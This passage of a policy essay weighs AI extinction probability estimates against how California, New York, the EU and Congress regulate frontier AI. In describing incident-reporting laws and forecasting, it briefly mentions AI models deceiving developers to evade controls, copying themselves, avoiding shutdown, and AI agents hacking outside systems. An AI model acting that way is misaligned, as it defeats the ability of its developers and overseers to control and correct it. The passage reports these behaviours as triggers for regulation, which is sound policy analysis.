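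Hubinger's figure is also far above the survey results. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and Hubinger gives more than three times that for a single decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, a less extreme event over a longer time. People who speak out are probably more worried than their colleagues. But Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior staff were generally more concerned.

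Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a one in ten chance of a plane crash. Outsiders understand Hubinger correctly if he means 10% as a credence, but misunderstand him if he means mainly that nobody knows. This ambiguity is a good example of a problem Narayanan and Kapoor warned about in 2024, that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers.

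Some people suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing before its stock market listing. Coxon, at least, had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Many leading figures in AI had also said similar things for years, which makes a stunt less likely without making the number more accurate.

It is hard to tell how much the 10% added to the warning. Coxon's post, which gave no number, passed 110 million views by 9 September. Hubinger's reply made the story bigger, but he was also senior and said bluntly that AI could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, drew attention the same week by warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He and Marks both warned without giving a percentage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would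 prefer experts to do. The public also had other reasons to listen. AI agents had recently hacked outside systems, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and many Americans already disliked AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't answered the most essential question, what anyone should do about the risk. Hubinger's percentage doesn't help answer it either, because it doesn't indicate which policies would lower the risk.

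### How officials answered

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing the AI race to China, and put the American lead at about a year. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Trump gave no probability, but his answer has much the same effect on policy as a probability close to zero. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of losing the race by ten percentage points and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At Hubinger's 10%, the cut is one percentage point, so the slowdown is worthwhile if extinction would be more than ten times as bad as losing the race. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, extinction would have to be more than about 260 times as bad, and at one in a million, more than a million times. The comparison is rough because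 Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and the superforecasters' runs to 2100. A president can make this choice without stating a probability, but still has to judge how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's burden-of-proof rule requires only the people who want the slowdown, and not Trump, to justify their estimate. Applying it here is uncomfortable because Trump gave reporters no more support for his view than Hubinger had given for the 10%.

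Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had quickly made public calls for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. None of the lawmakers Solender quotes mentions the 10%. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That is only one person's reaction, but it shows that a high estimate can put an official off.

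Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a priority for 2027. Nobody in Solender's account compares the risk from AI with that from pandemics or nuclear war, though Hickman had argued that governments need numbers for that kind of comparison.

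Campaigners didn't rely on a probability either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They described the risks as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential", but their evidence was that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. Senators can check whether the incidents happened even if they doubt every estimate of p(doom). The groups asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

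### Which developers California and New York regulate

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses computing power and revenue to determine which duties an AI company has, and neither test requires a forecast. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It has extra duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

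The legislature also set the harm far below extinction. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
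- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers likelihood only through the words "foreseeable and material", and it attaches no percentage to them. Two companies could estimate the chance of such an incident at 1% and 0.01%, and both would have to argue about whether the risk was material.

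A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

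Computing power is a crude test of how dangerous a model is, because it measures only the work that went into it. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might become dangerous later and require another law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. An extinction probability would do badly on the three criteria the department has to consider: whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

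The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same tests for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they operate a frontier model in New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law that also focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

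All this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, since transparency and incident reports are useful whether or not AI threatens extinction. But the resemblance isn't evidence that they influenced the laws. In SB 53, the California legislature credits the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the group after vetoing the state's 2024 AI safety bill, and SB 53 is a much narrower attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors endorsed transparency in a joint statement published two months after California enacted the law.

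### What incident reports can add

In both states, critical safety incidents include warning signs as well as actual disasters. One such warning sign is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hickman wanted forecasters to look for precursors like this.

Forecasts could help an agency decide how worried to be about such an incident report. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that evidence of AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown would raise their risk estimates tenfold. An official could ask forecasters in advance how much each kind of incident would change their estimates, and then compare their answers with the reports that come in.

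The reports could also supply some of the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York's office will do so from 2028. But both laws exempt the reports themselves from public records requests, so outsiders won't have a right to see them.

Even complete records would leave the probability of extinction very uncertain. Suppose the chance of an incident with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, the kind of power law that titotal discusses for terrorism. After 30 incidents with at least 50 deaths each, an analyst who estimated *a* at 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1, because the standard error is roughly *a*/√30. Extinction would mean eight billion deaths, 160 million times as many as 50, so it would be about 13,000 times rarer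 than an incident with at least 50 deaths if *a* is 0.5, and 160 million times rarer if *a* is 1. The probability of extinction would therefore be uncertain by a factor of more than 10,000, even if the same curve held all the way up to extinction.

### Estimates under the European code

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must estimate probabilities, though not specifically the probability of extinction. The code is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, according to the chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, whose 20% estimate of a global catastrophe featured in Alexander's defence.

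The chapter applies to models that could pose "systemic" risks. For each of these models, a developer must:

1. identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for them
2. gather evidence, test the model, and work out how harm could come about
3. estimate the probability and severity of the harm
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin
5. go ahead only if it is, and otherwise add protections or hold the model back and assess it again

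Unlike a p(doom), the estimate in the third step covers one kind of harm from one model, and the developer has to explain it to the EU's AI Office. The developer can give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage, but the code also allows "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. As Alexander pointed out, "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%. If the harm would cost €1 billion, the expected loss is €50 million at 5% and €250 million at 25%, and a regulator who reads only the word can't tell which the developer meant.

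CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers then compare their estimates with criteria they have set in advance. These criteria are usually tiers. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and including risk estimates in the definition is optional. A company could therefore describe the probability in words and base its actual threshold on a capability.

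When developers set the safety margin, they have to allow for weaknesses in their assessments, and one of the code's examples is how accurate similar assessments were in the past. This makes calibration part of the process. It should work reasonably well for harms that happen often enough to check, but extinction has no such history. For risks that scientific data can't yet settle, the code cites the precautionary principle but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

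Forecasts have a clearer role in planning. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may use probability distributions and combined forecasts, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept capability forecasts like these. But most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a company that relied on them could reach the next tier before its safeguards were ready.

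### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare a model's test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk. A company might decide, for example, to add protections once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The article describes the code's risk estimates as a major advance on this practice.

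Capability thresholds have a real advantage, because people who disagree about p(doom) can agree on a test result. But the result covers only part of the risk. In a simple case:

P(harm) = P(model is capable) × P(harm | model is capable)

Suppose two companies run the same tests and both conclude that a model is 90% likely to have a dangerous capability. One thinks its safeguards leave a 0.1% chance of serious harm if the model has the capability, and the other thinks similar safeguards leave a 5% chance. Their overall estimates are 0.09% and 4.5%, and the tests don't help resolve this fiftyfold difference. Whoever chose the capability threshold also had to judge, at least roughly, how likely a model above it was to cause harm.

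A regulator could instead set a numerical limit, such as a chance of no more than one in 10,000 per year that any given model causes an incident with more than 50 deaths. Showing from experience that the risk was below this limit, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 30,000 incident-free "model-years" (one model in use for one year). Ten models in use for three years give only 30. If the true risk were 5% a year, 500 times the limit, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing no incident in that time.

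The regulator would therefore have to rely on a model of how the harm comes about and check each step. That may be practical for a cyberattack on a power grid, since engineers can test the grid's defences. For extinction, this approach faces Narayanan and Kapoor's original objection that nobody has a reliable theory of the event.

Developers also have a legal reason to be careful about what they publish. California and New York bar them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own frontier models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Hubinger's 10% doesn't contradict a company's claim that its present models are low-risk, because he was talking about what AI might do over a decade. A company would be in a weaker legal position if it told the public that a model was safe while its own assessment put the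 chance of a disaster at several per cent.

### The federal proposals

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

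Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding safety standards.

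Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective, so they would probably oppose the MONITOR Act. But its supporters might not need an extinction probability to answer them. If officials blocked a model because it had helped testers plan an attack, the developer could examine the test, repeat it and dispute the result. Such a test would come much closer to the justification Narayanan and Kapoor require than a survey of experts' fears would. Officials would still have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model, and some developers would disagree with their decision.

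Since Trump's reply in September, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in May that the government was doing nothing concrete about audits. The administration evidently sees reasons for audits even though Trump says he has no concerns about extinction.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is harder to defend without a judgement about extinction or something nearly as bad. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had already proposed a ban by 9 September, so Hubinger's figure can't have contributed much to the idea. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so officials can't test one. Anyone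 who supports a permanent ban has to believe that the danger of such a system would outweigh its possible benefits, and opponents will reasonably ask how likely the danger is.
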